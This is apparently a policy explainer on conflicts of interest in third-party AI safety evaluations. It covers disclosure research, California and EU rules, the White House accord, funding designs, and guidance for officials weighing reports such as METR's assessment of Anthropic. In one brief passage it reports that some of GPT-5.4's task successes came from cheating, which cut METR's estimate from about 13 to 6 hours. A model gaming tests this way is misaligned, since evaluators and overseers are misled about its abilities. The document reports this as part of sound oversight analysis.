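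In American medicine, outsiders can also check many disclosures. Since 2013, drug and device companies have had to record their payments to doctors for a public database. Researchers have repeatedly used it to find payments that authors had not disclosed in their articles. Readers of an AI evaluation mostly have to take the evaluator's word. If developers published what they had given each evaluator, including free tokens and job offers to its staff, readers could compare that with what the evaluator disclosed.

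### When disclosure backfires

Even a complete and honest disclosure may not protect the reader. Daylian Cain, George Loewenstein and Don Moore tested this in *The Dirt on Coming Clean* (2005) by asking people to guess the value of the coins in several jars. The guessers saw each jar only briefly and from a distance, but received a suggestion from an adviser who had examined it closely. The guessers earned more for accuracy. Some advisers also earned more when the guess was accurate, while others earned more when it was high. Only some of the guessers with a conflicted adviser were told about the conflict.

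| Adviser's incentive | Average suggestion | Average guess |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | About $16 | About $14 |
| High guesses, undisclosed | About $20 | About $17 |
| High guesses, disclosed | About $24 | About $18 |

Disclosing the advisers' conflict of interest raised the values they suggested by about $4. The guessers became more suspicious, but they subtracted only about $3 more from the advice. With disclosure, the guessers earned less and the advisers earned more. Cain and colleagues suggest that advisers exaggerated partly to offset the discount they expected, and partly because they felt exaggeration was more acceptable once the listener had been warned.

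Unlike the advisers in the experiment, who had little to fear from exaggerating, an AI evaluator has a reputation to lose and usually publishes evidence that other specialists will read. Evaluators most resemble those advisers when a developer has redacted the evidence, because the reader then can't check it and, as in the experiment, has to guess how much to discount for bias.

Later experiments were more encouraging. In *Nothing to Declare* (2014), Sunita Sah and Loewenstein let advisers choose whether to have a conflict of interest, and more of them avoided one when they knew they would have to disclose it. Disclosure rules may therefore do most of their good before anyone writes a report, by discouraging conflicts. An evaluator who knows that job discussions will be disclosed on the first page has a good reason to postpone them until the work is finished.

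Sah, Loewenstein and Cain found in *The Burden of Disclosure* (2013) that people trusted an adviser less after the adviser disclosed a conflict of interest but felt more pressure to follow the advice, partly because refusing would imply that the adviser was corrupt. The pressure eased when someone else disclosed the conflict or when people could decide in private. An official should therefore read about an evaluator's conflicts before a briefing and avoid making decisions while the evaluator is in the room.

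Readers can also discount for a disclosed conflict too little or too much. Leslie John and colleagues (2019) ran a trial at a medical journal in which some peer reviewers saw the authors' conflict disclosures and others did not. The two groups rated the manuscripts about equally, so the disclosures seem to have had no effect on expert readers. Aaron Kesselheim and colleagues (2012) showed doctors summaries of invented drug trials, and the doctors trusted company-funded trials less even when the methods were excellent. A disclosure such as "this evaluator received free tokens" could similarly lead one legislator to ignore the conflict and another to dismiss a sound report.

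A disclosure would help more if it listed the conclusions the conflict could affect. For example, METR might write that the evaluator in talks with Anthropic ran six interviews but took no part in the benchmark analysis. A reader could then trust the benchmark figures as before and be more careful with the interviews.

### Choosing between disclosure, recusal and prohibition

The right remedy depends mainly on whether one person or the whole organization has the conflict, and on whether readers can realistically adjust for it.

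| Remedy | Conflicts it suits |
|---|---|
| Disclosure | Old consulting work on another subject; gifts from many small donors; a major donor's shares in AI companies; strong public views about AI |
| Recusal | Job talks; shares in the developer or a close rival; a partner or close relative who works there; recent employment there; having helped build the safeguard under test |
| Prohibition | Ownership or control by any developer; pay that depends on the findings; a major sales partnership with the developer; a developer's right to change or block conclusions |

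Disclosure is enough for weaker ties and for ties an evaluator can't cut without closing down. Recusal is better when a single person stands to gain, because someone else can usually do the work. AI evaluators should count ties to a developer's competitors, as the heart associations do, because a few developers compete for the same customers and investors.

When a whole organization has a conflict of interest, no one on its staff is free of the conflict and able to take over the work. Accenture would still profit from Claude's sales even if it removed every consultant who sells Claude from the evaluation team. A prohibition need not stop the work. Such an organization can still find real flaws, and the developer should want it to, but neither the organization nor the developer should call the result independent.

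Some conflicts fall between these groups. If the head of a small evaluator has a partner who works at a developer, recusal may do little, because whoever takes over still depends on the head for pay and promotion. The evaluator could ask its board to supervise any project involving that developer and approve the report. If the board is also close to the developer, the evaluator should leave the work to another organization.

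## What do laws require, and who else could appoint and pay evaluators?

An evaluator can adopt a strict conflict-of-interest policy, but it can't stop a developer from hiring a less careful competitor. A law could prevent that. California and dozens of countries want mandatory AI audits, according to LAist's *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure* (2026). The main rules adopted so far bar some conflicts of interest but still let developers choose their evaluators.

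California's governor, Gavin Newsom, signed two laws on AI auditors on 9 September 2026. SB 813 directs the state's Government Operations Agency to designate "independent verification organizations", meaning auditors with proven expertise in AI risk. AB 1405 creates a public registry of AI auditors. The European Union has a Code of Practice for developers of general-purpose AI models. Six American companies signed an accord with the White House on 29 September.

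| Rule | Who chooses the evaluator | Who pays | Main conflicts barred | Who can enforce it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB 813 | The developer, if it wants one | Usually the developer | Pay that depends on the result; control by the developer | The agency can suspend or end a designation |
| AB 1405 | The audited company | Usually the audited company | Ties likely to impair independence; auditing one's own work; job talks during the audit | The agency can remove the auditor or refer it to the Attorney General |
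| EU Code | The developer | Usually the developer | Dependence on the developer | The European AI Office |
| White House Accord | The developer | The developer | None in law | Nobody in law |

### California's two laws

SB 813 lets a verification organization take payment from the company it assesses "at reasonable market rates", but the payment can't depend on the result (signed text in GovBuddy's *SB 813*, 2026). This rules out a bonus for a clean report, but the organization can still hope to be hired again, and that hope was enough to corrupt the pollution audits in Gujarat.

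The agency must also consider whether an applicant has "no operational or management dependence" on the company under assessment. The law is less strict about money and allows financial relationships as long as they don't affect the organization's judgment. A firm that earned 80% of its income from Anthropic could therefore argue that it was fit to assess Anthropic. The agency has until 1 January 2028 to write detailed criteria and could close this gap by limiting income from any one client. The international ethics code for accountants, for example, requires extra safeguards when a firm gets more than 15% of its fees from one large public client.

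SB 813 doesn't require any developer to hire a verification organization, so a developer that expects a bad verdict can decline to hire one. The law's sponsor, Sen. Jerry McNerney, calls it a "voluntary flexible framework" in *Newsom Signs McNerney’s Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks*.

A favorable audit could still help a developer who is sued over harm caused by an AI model, because an audit under the state's standards is relevant evidence, though not conclusive. This gives developers a reason to shop for a lenient auditor, and SB 813 doesn't make them disclose earlier audits that reached worse conclusions. The injured person's lawyers might find those audits, but the public probably wouldn't. The agency could reduce this problem by making each verification organization report every assessment it starts, including those the client cancels.

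Verification organizations must report to the state every year on their methods and on changes in their funding. If they redact anything, they must describe what they removed and why, and keep the full text for five years. This redaction rule covers only the documents that the organizations file about themselves, but it would be a good rule for assessments of AI models too.

AB 1405 has stricter rules on conflicts. According to the text in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), an auditor can't audit a company if a financial, business, employment or other tie to it "would reasonably be expected to impair" the auditor's independence. A reasonable audit fee alone doesn't count as such a tie. Auditors can't review systems they helped build. People can't "seek, solicit, negotiate for, or accept employment" with the company while they are working on its audit.

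If METR's assessment of Anthropic had come under these rules, the evaluator who was discussing a job at Anthropic would have had to end the talks or leave the project. Accenture's sales partnership with Anthropic also looks like the kind of business tie the law prohibits, though Accenture could argue about what is reasonable. But AB 1405 covers only audits of the controls a company needs to comply with state law. Much of what embedded evaluators do, such as measuring how fast a developer is improving its models, probably falls outside it.

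Earlier drafts of AB 1405 barred auditors from joining a company for 12 months after auditing it. The final law removes this useful cooling-off period, so auditors can start job talks with the company as soon as the audit ends. The drafts also barred anyone the company had employed in the previous year from working on the audit, while the final law bars only those who had a significant role in whatever is being audited. This change is sensible because it lets auditors recruit former insiders.

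Three other features of AB 1405 limit what it can do for the public:

- The auditor must give its report to the audited company, but nobody has to publish it.
- Licensed accountants can follow their profession's independence rules instead, and the state's accountancy board investigates complaints about them. Those rules are demanding, but two regulators may interpret independence differently.
- The law protects an auditor's employees when they report that the auditor has broken its rules. That protection wouldn't cover an employee who thought the auditor had followed the rules but that the developer's model was dangerous.

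The registry doesn't have to open until 1 January 2029. Newsom has ordered state agencies to speed up work on both laws.

### Compulsory evaluators in California

Newsom also asked four experts to advise on stronger rules: Jason Goldman, a former White House technology official, and the professors Gillian Hadfield, Alondra Nelson and Rob Reich. The state published their report on 18 November. According to the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026), the report recommends that the state set baseline safety standards and require independent testing while companies train, develop and deploy their models. State officials could also order a company to shut down a dangerous system in an emergency.

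If developers could still choose their evaluator, compulsory testing would give them more reason to look for a lenient one. On 7 December, Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who wrote AB 1405, introduced a bill that would let the state choose the evaluator. Her *ASSURE Act AI Safety Standards, Uniform Review, and Enforcement Act* (2026) describes "state-assigned embedded evaluators" at developers that spend more than $100 million a year on research and development for the most advanced models.

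Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *RTFB* that the bill, AB 1, is co-sponsored by the state's Justice Department and Encode, the advocacy group that OpenAI subpoenaed in 2025. Mowshowitz endorses the bill and thinks it goes further than the November report in some places. The legislature has only just received it, and the details could change.

Congress could also override California's law. The Trump administration recommended a national framework in March 2026, and its wider policy has been to remove rules it considers burdensome, according to CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*. States have continued to pass AI laws anyway.

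### The European Union's Code and its reserve power

Under the EU's Code of Practice, published in July 2025, developers of the most capable models should have qualified outsiders evaluate those models, in addition to running their own tests. The Code defines independence more strictly than SB 813, because it also rules out financial dependence on the developer. Read literally, that would exclude a firm that gets most of its income from one developer, but the developer still finds and appoints the evaluator.

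A developer can skip outside evaluation under two exceptions. The first applies if its model is similar to, or no riskier than, one already shown to be acceptably safe. The second applies if it has searched early and found nobody suitable, although it must then allow for the extra uncertainty when it decides whether the risk is acceptable. The second exception is realistic while evaluators are scarce, but it lets a developer benefit from the scarcity. A developer that offered harsh terms might get few applicants and then report that its search had failed. The AI Office could check this by asking who applied and why the developer rejected them.

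Developers can choose whether to sign the Code, but they must comply with the law behind it, the EU's AI Act. Those that don't sign must show in some other way that they manage the most serious risks. Since August 2026, the European Commission, which includes the AI Office, has been able to fine developers of general-purpose models up to 3% of their worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

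The AI Act also gives the Commission a stronger power than anything in the Code. If the information from a developer isn't enough, or if a model may pose a serious risk across the EU, the Commission can demand access to the model and evaluate it or appoint outside experts to do so. Those experts must be independent of every AI developer, which would exclude a competitor's employees.

A reserve power can be useful even if the Commission rarely uses it, because a developer that hires a lenient evaluator risks having officials send a stricter one. But that risk has to be large enough for developers to notice, and the Commission will need qualified experts with no ties to developers.

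### The White House Accord

OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI signed "The White House Accord on Super Intelligence", as Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026) reported in *AISN #83*. Its four parts are safety controls, internal monitoring, independent audits and board oversight. The accord is voluntary but "morally binding" and leaves room for later federal legislation, according to Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety* (2026).

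The companies have agreed to hire outside auditors by 31 December but set January dates for standards on safety controls and for reviews by their boards, according to *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026). A company could therefore choose its auditor before settling the standards the auditor will apply. If it then asked the auditor to help write those standards, the auditor would be judging its own work.

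The accord's effect will depend on what each company accepts as an independent audit. OpenAI has presented its embedded assessments as fulfilling its commitments under the accord, and one of its four assessors, Goodfire, has the role partly to help debug training. The Federal Trade Commission can act against companies that deceive consumers, so it might pursue a developer that promised an audit and never commissioned one, but hiring a friendly auditor would probably not count as deception.

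The accord's deadline is its main advantage. California's registry may not open for two years, and companies and evaluators could still learn from a poor audit in January how to do a better one. But Duball is right to describe the arrangement as self-regulation in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*.

### A pooled fund

Developers could pay into a common fund that hires evaluators, so no evaluator would depend on a fee from the company it examines. A small fund of this kind already exists for research. The Frontier Model Forum set up its AI Safety Fund in 2023 with more than $10 million from Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and several philanthropists.

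Pooled funding protects evaluators better against pressure to favour one developer than against pressure to go easy on the whole industry. If the six companies that signed the accord contributed equally to a fund for evaluations, a company that disliked a report could withdraw only a sixth of the money. But some findings would annoy all six, such as evidence that they need to test models for months longer before release, and the fund's board would then risk losing all its money.

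Voluntary contributors may also expect something in return. In February 2001, Enron was considering donating $500,000 to the body that sets international accounting standards. According to an email that Senator Carl Levin made public in 2002, an Enron executive wanted to know whether the money would bring any formal or informal access to the process. Enron never made the donation. Congress later replaced voluntary contributions to the US accounting standard-setter with a compulsory fee.

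An AI fund could reduce the problem by requiring developers to commit money for five years and keeping their employees and investors off its board. Someone would still have to appoint the board, and if the developers did, they would indirectly control the evaluators.

Pooling the money would also achieve little if a developer could still pick any evaluator and send the bill to the fund.

### A levy, with evaluators assigned by a public body

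A government could both require the payments and assign the evaluators. This design is closest to the one that worked in Gujarat and to the credit-rating plan that the SEC never adopted.

Assignment makes leniency much less useful as a way to win business. Suppose there are ten qualified evaluators and two are lenient. A developer that chooses its own can get a lenient one every time. If a public body picks at random, the developer gets a lenient one 20% of the time. If it picks two to work separately, the chance that both are lenient is

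$$\frac{2}{10} \times \frac{1}{9} \approx 2\%.$$

A levy based on research spending could raise enough money without ruining small companies. At a rate of 0.5%, a developer that spent $100 million a year would pay $500,000, roughly enough for one senior evaluator. That level of spending is the threshold for AB 1's strictest rules. A developer that spent $10 billion would pay $50 million. The evaluators' income would not depend on whether their reports pleased the developer.

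Evaluators would instead depend on whoever sets the levy and makes the assignments. Fees from drug companies pay for much of the US Food and Drug Administration's work on new medicines. Congress must renew the fees every five years, after the agency negotiates their terms with the industry. Supporters point out that the money has made reviews much faster, but critics worry that it has also made the agency too concerned with speed, which is what the companies want. An AI levy would be safer if the law fixed the rate for a long period and the companies had no part in negotiating the responsible agency's targets.

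To keep assigned evaluators careful, the public body could repeat a sample of their tests and give more assignments to those whose results it could reproduce. It would have to judge them on the quality of their evidence rather than on how many problems they found, or evaluators would have a reason to exaggerate.

### Direct government evaluation

A government can employ the evaluators itself and give them a legal right to enter the companies they evaluate. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission stations inspectors at each nuclear power plant and limits how long they can stay at one plant so that they remain objective. Government examiners have also worked inside large American banks for years.

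Public employment doesn't guarantee an evaluator's independence. After the 2008 financial crisis, the Federal Reserve Bank of New York asked the finance professor David Beim to find out why its bank supervisors had missed so much. Beim's 2009 report found that they had been too deferential to the banks. The banks didn't pay these examiners, but the examiners needed the banks' cooperation to get information, much as METR needs Anthropic's.

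A public evaluator that lacks expertise may also have to get it from the companies it evaluates. The US Federal Aviation Administration lets some employees of aircraft manufacturers do certification work on its behalf. Boeing employees did some of this work on the 737 MAX, a model involved in two crashes, one in 2018 and one in 2019, that killed 346 people. Congressional investigators later criticised the arrangement for its conflicts of interest. A government AI institute with too few staff could easily come to rely on developers' own tests in the same way.

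Political pressure on public evaluators can also differ between governments. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up the administration's terms for AI companies as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." In California, a state evaluator could instead face pressure to find problems. Johnson (2026), in *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases*, notes that Newsom is widely expected to run for president and has attacked Trump for leaving regulation to the companies. His case would be weaker if the state's evaluator found nothing wrong.

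These opposite pressures are a good reason to have more than one public evaluator. If evaluators answering to the federal government and to California's government both found a model dangerous, it would be hard to blame the result on party politics. That benefit would disappear if both relied on the same contractor.

### Audits paid for by insurers

An insurer that has to pay for the damage an AI model causes has a financial reason to want an accurate audit. This has worked elsewhere. In the 1890s, fire insurers backed a laboratory that grew into the testing company UL Solutions, because they wanted to know which electrical products were likely to start fires.

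The insurer's interest stops at the limit of its policy, however. Suppose an audit reduces the yearly chance of a disaster by $\Delta p$, the disaster would cause a loss of $L$, and the policy pays at most $M$. Then

$$\text{value of the audit to the insurer} = \Delta p \times \min(L, M).$$

If a disaster would cost $100 billion and an insurance policy would pay at most $1 billion, an audit that reduces the yearly risk from 0.2% to 0.1% is worth $100 million a year to society but only $1 million to the insurer. The insurer would therefore buy a much cheaper audit than the public needs. A government could require larger policies, but insurers may refuse to sell them for a risk they can't estimate.

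Insurers also have little reason to publish what they find. A public report of a serious weakness could help injured people sue the developer, and the insurer would have to pay their claims. Insurance is therefore better suited to funding audits for frequent, limited harms, such as AI agents damaging other companies' computers, than to funding public warnings about catastrophe.

### Licensed private auditors

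Jack Clark and Gillian Hadfield proposed in *Regulatory Markets for AI Safety* (2019) that governments license private regulators and require AI companies to hire one. The government would set the results it wanted, and the regulators would compete to find the best way to achieve them. Clark worked at OpenAI at the time and later co-founded Anthropic. Hadfield was one of the four experts who advised Newsom.

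The proposal is attractive mainly because private firms can hire quickly and change their methods without waiting for a new law. But companies would still choose their regulators, so the regulators may compete to be lenient. SB 813 has the same weakness and makes participation voluntary. According to California State Assembly staff, an earlier version of the bill would have created a state commission to publish both minimum standards and more demanding ones. That commission would have given auditors less room to compete by lowering their standards.

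Licensing can work only if the regulator catches lenient auditors often enough. Suppose a lenient report wins an auditor an extra $2 million, and losing its licence would cost it $30 million in future income. The auditor has a financial reason to be honest only if the chance of being caught is more than one in fifteen. A regulator that only reads the auditors' own paperwork probably won't catch lenient reports that often, but one that repeats a tenth of the audits might, if it can recognise a bad one.

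Licensed auditors also depend on the regulator, which could threaten to revoke a licence because it disliked a finding. AB 1405 gives auditors some protection by requiring written notice and a chance to correct or contest the problem before they lose their registration. The draft federal bill that would make CAISI the main licensing body would need to include similar protection, especially for auditors whose findings embarrass the administration.

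Evaluators wouldn't all have to join one system. Donor-funded groups such as METR could continue to work outside it, and would be well placed to notice if the official auditors became too lenient. AB 1405 could make that harder, because from 2029 an unregistered group can't conduct an audit that the law covers, even for free. California should clarify that independent research on a public model isn't such an audit.

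### Cost, expertise and security

The Government Operations Agency estimated that an earlier version of AB 1405 would cost $5–10 million a year, according to the Senate Appropriations Committee's *AB 1405 (Bauer-Kahan)* (2025). The final law lets the agency recover its costs through registration fees. If 50 auditors split the estimated cost equally, each would pay $100,000 to $200,000 a year. A large consulting firm could easily afford this, but a small nonprofit might not register, leaving the audits to firms with the most other business to protect. The agency could instead charge in proportion to income from audits, or the legislature could cover part of the cost.

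Developers may also object to paying for a separate audit in every state. New York and Illinois already have frameworks similar to SB 53, California's 2025 law on AI transparency, according to *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026), a report from the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace. SB 813 requires the state to accept reports prepared for similar rules if they meet SB 813's own requirements. This is a sensible way to save money, but one lenient audit could then satisfy several governments, so each state should keep the right to order a second audit.

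The shortage of experts is harder to solve. *Trust but Verify* concludes that California needs a stronger evaluation ecosystem, and its list of contributors shows how few people with the right knowledge are free of ties. Since working on it, one of its 13 authors has moved to Anthropic, two to Coefficient Giving, and one to the state office that would issue emergency orders under AB 1. A member of its advisory group has moved to OpenAI. The report discloses all these moves, and they don't suggest that anyone slanted it.

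A public body that assigned evaluators could make better use of existing experts. Experts now go where developers invite them, but a public body could send them to the models that seem most dangerous. It could also assign someone with recent ties to OpenAI to evaluate Google's models instead. Over a few years, stable funding from a levy would let evaluators train people who have never worked for a developer.

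SB 813 deals with the shortage partly by requiring engineers from competing AI companies to join the working groups that help the state develop its standards. The engineers know which tests are practical, but they also have an incentive to favor easy ones. The state could publish each company's proposals and leave the decisions to people with no stake in the outcome.

Developers' most serious objection is security. Every outsider who can examine an unreleased model could leak its secrets or be recruited by a foreign spy. A government office that collected evidence from every developer would be an especially attractive target. Evaluators could instead leave the evidence on each developer's premises, as bank examiners can, and take away only their conclusions and supporting notes. SB 813 also lets the state end an organization's designation over cybersecurity lapses.

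Developers shouldn't be able to use security concerns to veto who examines them. A developer could object to a particular person and explain why to an official with the necessary clearance. If the official agreed, the public body would choose the replacement.

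## How should a policymaker weigh a particular report?

For now, most evaluations that reach officials come from organizations that a developer chose or agreed to give access. An official who has to act on a report should first write down the claim the decision depends on. A single report can contain a solid measurement and a shaky forecast, and a conflict of interest may affect one much more than the other.

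### Eight questions about an evaluation

| Question | Where to look | What should lower confidence |
|---|---|---|
| Who appointed the evaluator, and who can drop it? | The developer's announcement; the contract terms, if published | The developer alone decides whether the evaluator comes back |
| How much of its income comes from interested parties? | Funding pages; tax filings | A large share from the developer, its staff or its investors; a list of donors without amounts |
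| What other business does it do with the developer or a rival? | Both companies' press releases | Joint products, consulting or investments worth more than the evaluation |
| What could its staff gain or lose? | Conflict disclosures; staff biographies | Shares, job talks or a recent job at the developer; a disclosure that covers only current employment |
| Who controls what it publishes? | Notes on review and redaction | The developer can change or block conclusions, or can remove text without readers knowing |
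| What did it see, and for how long? | The methods section | A few days of testing; a different version of the model; heavy use of the developer's own scores |
| Has it published findings that the developer or its own funders disliked? | Past reports; news of disputes | Many reports and no serious criticism |
| Can anyone else check the data? | Published data and logs; repeat tests by other teams | The main conclusion depends on evidence that only the evaluator and the developer have seen |

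The last question is the quickest place to start. If another team can rerun a test on a public model and get the same score, it matters much less who paid for the first run. Control over publication comes next, because good answers to the other questions can't make up for a developer's power to block unfavorable results. For the same reason, scoring a report by its number of good answers would be a mistake.

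A developer can control what an evaluator studies as well as the final text of the report. The Center for Democracy and Technology, a digital rights nonprofit, also considers whether the developer decides which systems an evaluator examines and which questions it may ask (CDT, 2025). A developer that steers an evaluator away from its riskiest model may avoid the most damaging findings without editing the report.

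The first two questions in the table are closely connected. Many evaluators are small and so can easily become financially dependent on the companies they assess, according to *A plan to fund independent assessments of general purpose AI* in Tech Policy Press. Others could survive without such ties. In the discussion of *Notes on axes of variation in third party risk assessment*, a member of Redwood Research, an AI safety group, wrote that losing its official relationships with developers would be "a bummer but by no means an existential threat". An official can ask any evaluator what would happen to its staff and projects if the developer never invited it back.

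Some answers will be missing from the report, but the evaluator may provide them by email. For example, an evaluator can easily confirm that nobody on its team has worked for the developer or held its shares since 2022, if that is true. If a contract prevents the evaluator from answering, that is a reason for less confidence.

### What a good report discloses

Government guidance can help a policymaker spot what a report leaves out. *What information should AI evaluators share?*, a post from Canada's innovation department (ISED), recommends that evaluators disclose at least the purpose of the evaluation, the method, the exact model and settings, the limits and uncertainty of the results, and any potential conflicts of interest, including the evaluator's relationship with the developer.

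ISED gives the example of a model that answers 83 of 100 questions correctly. The 95% confidence interval runs from 74% to 89%, so a rival that scores 87 may be no better. An official should give little weight to a ranking that depends on a gap this small.

ISED accepts that evaluators should sometimes withhold material, such as instructions for making weapons, methods for getting past safeguards, and test questions that developers could train on. When they do, they should explain how they built and checked the test. ISED also suggests that governments and other trusted bodies may receive more detail than the public, so an official who has only the public version should ask whether a fuller one exists. ISED's examples of material to withhold don't include commercial secrets, and it treats withholding as the evaluator's decision, although in METR's assessment of Anthropic, Anthropic made that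 decision.

Developers have also published advice. OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) recommends that reports state what claim the test supports, what system the evaluator tested, how much time and computing it used, and how it checked for results that could mislead. Two of its examples show why an official should care about such details:

- In a hacking test by Britain's AI Security Institute, raising the budget from 10 million to 100 million tokens improved performance by up to 59%, and performance was still rising. A low score from a small budget could make a dangerous model look safe.
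- METR's first estimate for OpenAI's GPT-5.4 was that it could complete tasks that take a person about 13 hours. After human reviewers found that some successes came from cheating, the estimate fell to about 6 hours.

OpenAI's list of what standards should require doesn't cover who paid the evaluator or who could edit its report. A developer can be a very good source on how tests go wrong, but officials shouldn't rely on it to tell them when developers have too much influence.

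*Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models*, guidance from a group of government bodies called the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, endorses preregistration. This means evaluators agree on their experiments, and even draft the report, before they start work on the model. If they publish the plan, a reader can see whether evaluators dropped a test after it gave an awkward result. The guidance does not cover how to interpret results, so officials have to decide for themselves how far a result should change their minds.

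### How much a pass or a fail should change your mind

All the numbers in this part are invented. Suppose an official thinks a model is as likely to be safe as unsafe. A strict evaluator passes 90% of safe models and 20% of unsafe ones. After a pass, the chance that the model is safe is

$$\frac{0.90}{0.90 + 0.20} \approx 82\%.$$

A lenient evaluator passes 95% of safe models and 70% of unsafe ones. Its pass raises the chance that a model is safe from 50% to only 0.95 / (0.95 + 0.70), or about 58%. The lenient evaluator is slightly better at recognising safe models, but its pass is weak evidence of safety because it also passes most unsafe models.

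A fail from the lenient evaluator is much more informative than a pass. Given 100 safe and 100 unsafe models, it fails 5 of the safe ones and 30 of the unsafe ones, so about 86% of the models it fails are unsafe. The strict evaluator fails 90 models, of which 80, or about 89%, are unsafe. If a conflict of interest gives an evaluator a reason to prefer good news, an official should therefore take its bad news almost as seriously as bad news from an independent evaluator.

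A conflict of interest can also bias an evaluator towards calling models unsafe. The evaluator might belong to a rival developer, sell protection against dangerous AI, or depend on donors who expect a catastrophe. Suppose such an evaluator passes only 60% of safe models and 5% of unsafe ones.

| Evaluator | Chance the model is safe after a pass | Chance the model is unsafe after a fail |
|---|---|---|
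| Strict | 82% | 89% |
| Lenient | 58% | 86% |
| Alarmist | 92% | 70% |

The most reassuring result in the table is a pass from the alarmist evaluator, while a fail from that evaluator is the weakest evidence of danger. Before discounting a report, an official therefore needs to know which result the evaluator had a reason to want.

Bad news from a lenient evaluator deserves extra weight only if it is serious. A firm that clears a model but recommends clearer documentation has done its client almost no harm, and may have included the criticism to look independent. The evaluator also has to be competent. If it failed 5% of safe models and 5% of unsafe ones, a fail would not help a policymaker judge whether a model was safe.

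Often an official won't know whether an evaluator is strict or lenient. If the two are equally likely, a pass raises the chance that the model is safe from 50% to about 67%. Answering the eight questions helps move that figure towards 82% if the evaluator seems strict, or 58% if it seems lenient. The questions are worth a day's work if the official would approve the model at 80% but not at 60%, and probably not if the decision would be the same either way.

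Nobody has published pass rates like these for AI evaluators. A government could estimate them by giving evaluators a set of models, some of which researchers had secretly altered to have serious flaws, and counting how many of the flawed models each evaluator caught. This would mostly measure competence, because an evaluator that knows it is being tested has a strong reason to be strict.

### Four reports that share a funder

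The formula for evaluators with similar beliefs also applies to reports from evaluators with the same funder. If the errors of each pair of reports have a correlation of $r$, then $n$ equally accurate reports are worth

$$\frac{n}{1 + (n-1)r}$$

fully independent reports. With $r = 0.6$, four reports count as 4 / 2.8, or about 1.4. Even a hundred such reports would count as fewer than 1.7. A fifth report from an equally accurate but unconnected evaluator would add a full 1.0, more than twice what the second, third and fourth added between them.

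If an official starts out thinking a model has a 50% chance of being safe, four fully independent passes from strict evaluators would raise that chance to 99.8%. If the four count as only 1.4 independent passes, the chance rises to only about 90%. This calculation is rough, because the formula is meant for numerical estimates rather than verdicts, but it shows how easily several favourable reports can produce too much confidence.

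A shared funder doesn't make $r$ equal to 0.6. A foundation that gives four groups 3% of their income each, and never comments on their work, may have no effect on their errors. Other links are often more important:

- Tests and data. Evaluators that use the same benchmark, or the developer's own scores, can share an error even if they have no funder in common.
- People. Bak-Coleman points out that Rajiv Dattani, a METR board member and its former chief operating officer, was also a founding adviser to Transluce. One shared adviser is a weak link, but it is a reason to look for others.
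- Method. If one group interviews a developer's staff and another attacks its safeguards, their errors may be fairly independent even if one donor pays for both.

Repetition is easier to deal with. When a minister's briefing, a company's letter and a news story all cite METR's estimate of Anthropic's progress, the official still has only one estimate.

### Judging a policy organization's brief

An official should judge the facts and recommendations in a policy brief separately, since a group can have its facts right and still recommend something mainly because it suits a donor.

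| Part of the brief | Question | Where to look | What should lower confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fact | Does the original source support the wording? | The footnote, then the source itself | Stronger wording than the source; a citation to an ally's brief |
| Fact | Do opponents of the recommendation accept it? | Their submissions and testimony | Only allies repeat it |
| Fact | Which relevant facts are missing? | Official reports; a brief from the other side | Everything missing would weaken the case |
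| Recommendation | Who would gain money, work or power? | Lists of donors and board members; the group's other programmes | The group or its donors would gain, and the brief doesn't mention it |
| Recommendation | Which forecasts or values does it depend on? | The step from the evidence to the proposal | The group writes as if the facts alone settled the question |
| Recommendation | Which alternatives did the group consider? | Rival proposals | No comparison with a cheaper, stricter or simpler option |

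Funding matters least for facts an official can look up in ten minutes. It matters more for the choice of facts, because a donor can pay for an accurate brief that covers only half of a problem. It matters most for recommendations, which even a careful reader can't prove right or wrong.

### Example: METR's assessment of Anthropic

METR's November assessment of Anthropic does well on some of the eight questions and badly on others. METR charged no fee, had unusually good access and controlled its own conclusions. It had also shown in May that it was willing to criticise an Anthropic report.

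However, *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, 2026) reports that Anthropic invited METR in. Anthropic can decline to invite METR again, and one of the evaluators was in talks about a job at Anthropic. The assessment does worst on the last question, because of the redactions that METR disclosed.

METR's claim that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before has some public support from benchmark scores. Anthropic could have gained from a higher or a lower number, so the direction of any bias is unclear, and it makes more sense to widen the range than to move the estimate. An official should plan for at least METR's own range of 1.3 to 3 times.

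METR's estimate that AI accounted for about 80% of the acceleration deserves less confidence. Brinsa reports that Anthropic's staff had no consensus on AI's share. In informal emoji polls on the company's Slack, staff said on average that its best internal model made them about 12 times faster at their work. METR considered this very loose evidence, and people can work much faster without the company's models improving at the same rate.

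The assessment is strong enough to justify preparing for faster progress and asking Anthropic for the missing evidence in confidence, as Liam Byrne has done. It would be a poor basis for writing a figure of two times or 80% into law.

### Example: a proposal for a clearinghouse

The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse*, a think tank brief from September 2026, proposes a new body to accredit AI evaluators, fund them and protect their independence. It also asserts that AI "safety claims still rely entirely on company-produced evaluations or company-selected vendors".

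An official could safely repeat that claim with "mostly" in place of "entirely". Developers ran about two-thirds of the evaluations cited in the system cards that researchers have mapped, and they usually choose the outsiders who run the rest. But Britain's AI Security Institute, which is neither a developer nor a vendor, also tests models, although it needs developers' cooperation. Anyone can test a model once it is public.

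The NTIA, a US Commerce Department agency with less to gain from outside evaluation, also supports the need for it. Its *Independent evaluations* concluded that self-assessments are "unlikely to be sufficient", partly because organizations may be more forgiving when they evaluate themselves.

The recommendation to create a clearinghouse needs a separate argument. If developers have too much say over who evaluates them, someone else should have more, but that could be a state agency that assigns evaluators, as California's AB 1 would require. A clearinghouse might be quicker to set up and easier to protect from politicians. However, evaluators would depend on it for both accreditation and money, so they might hesitate to criticise it.

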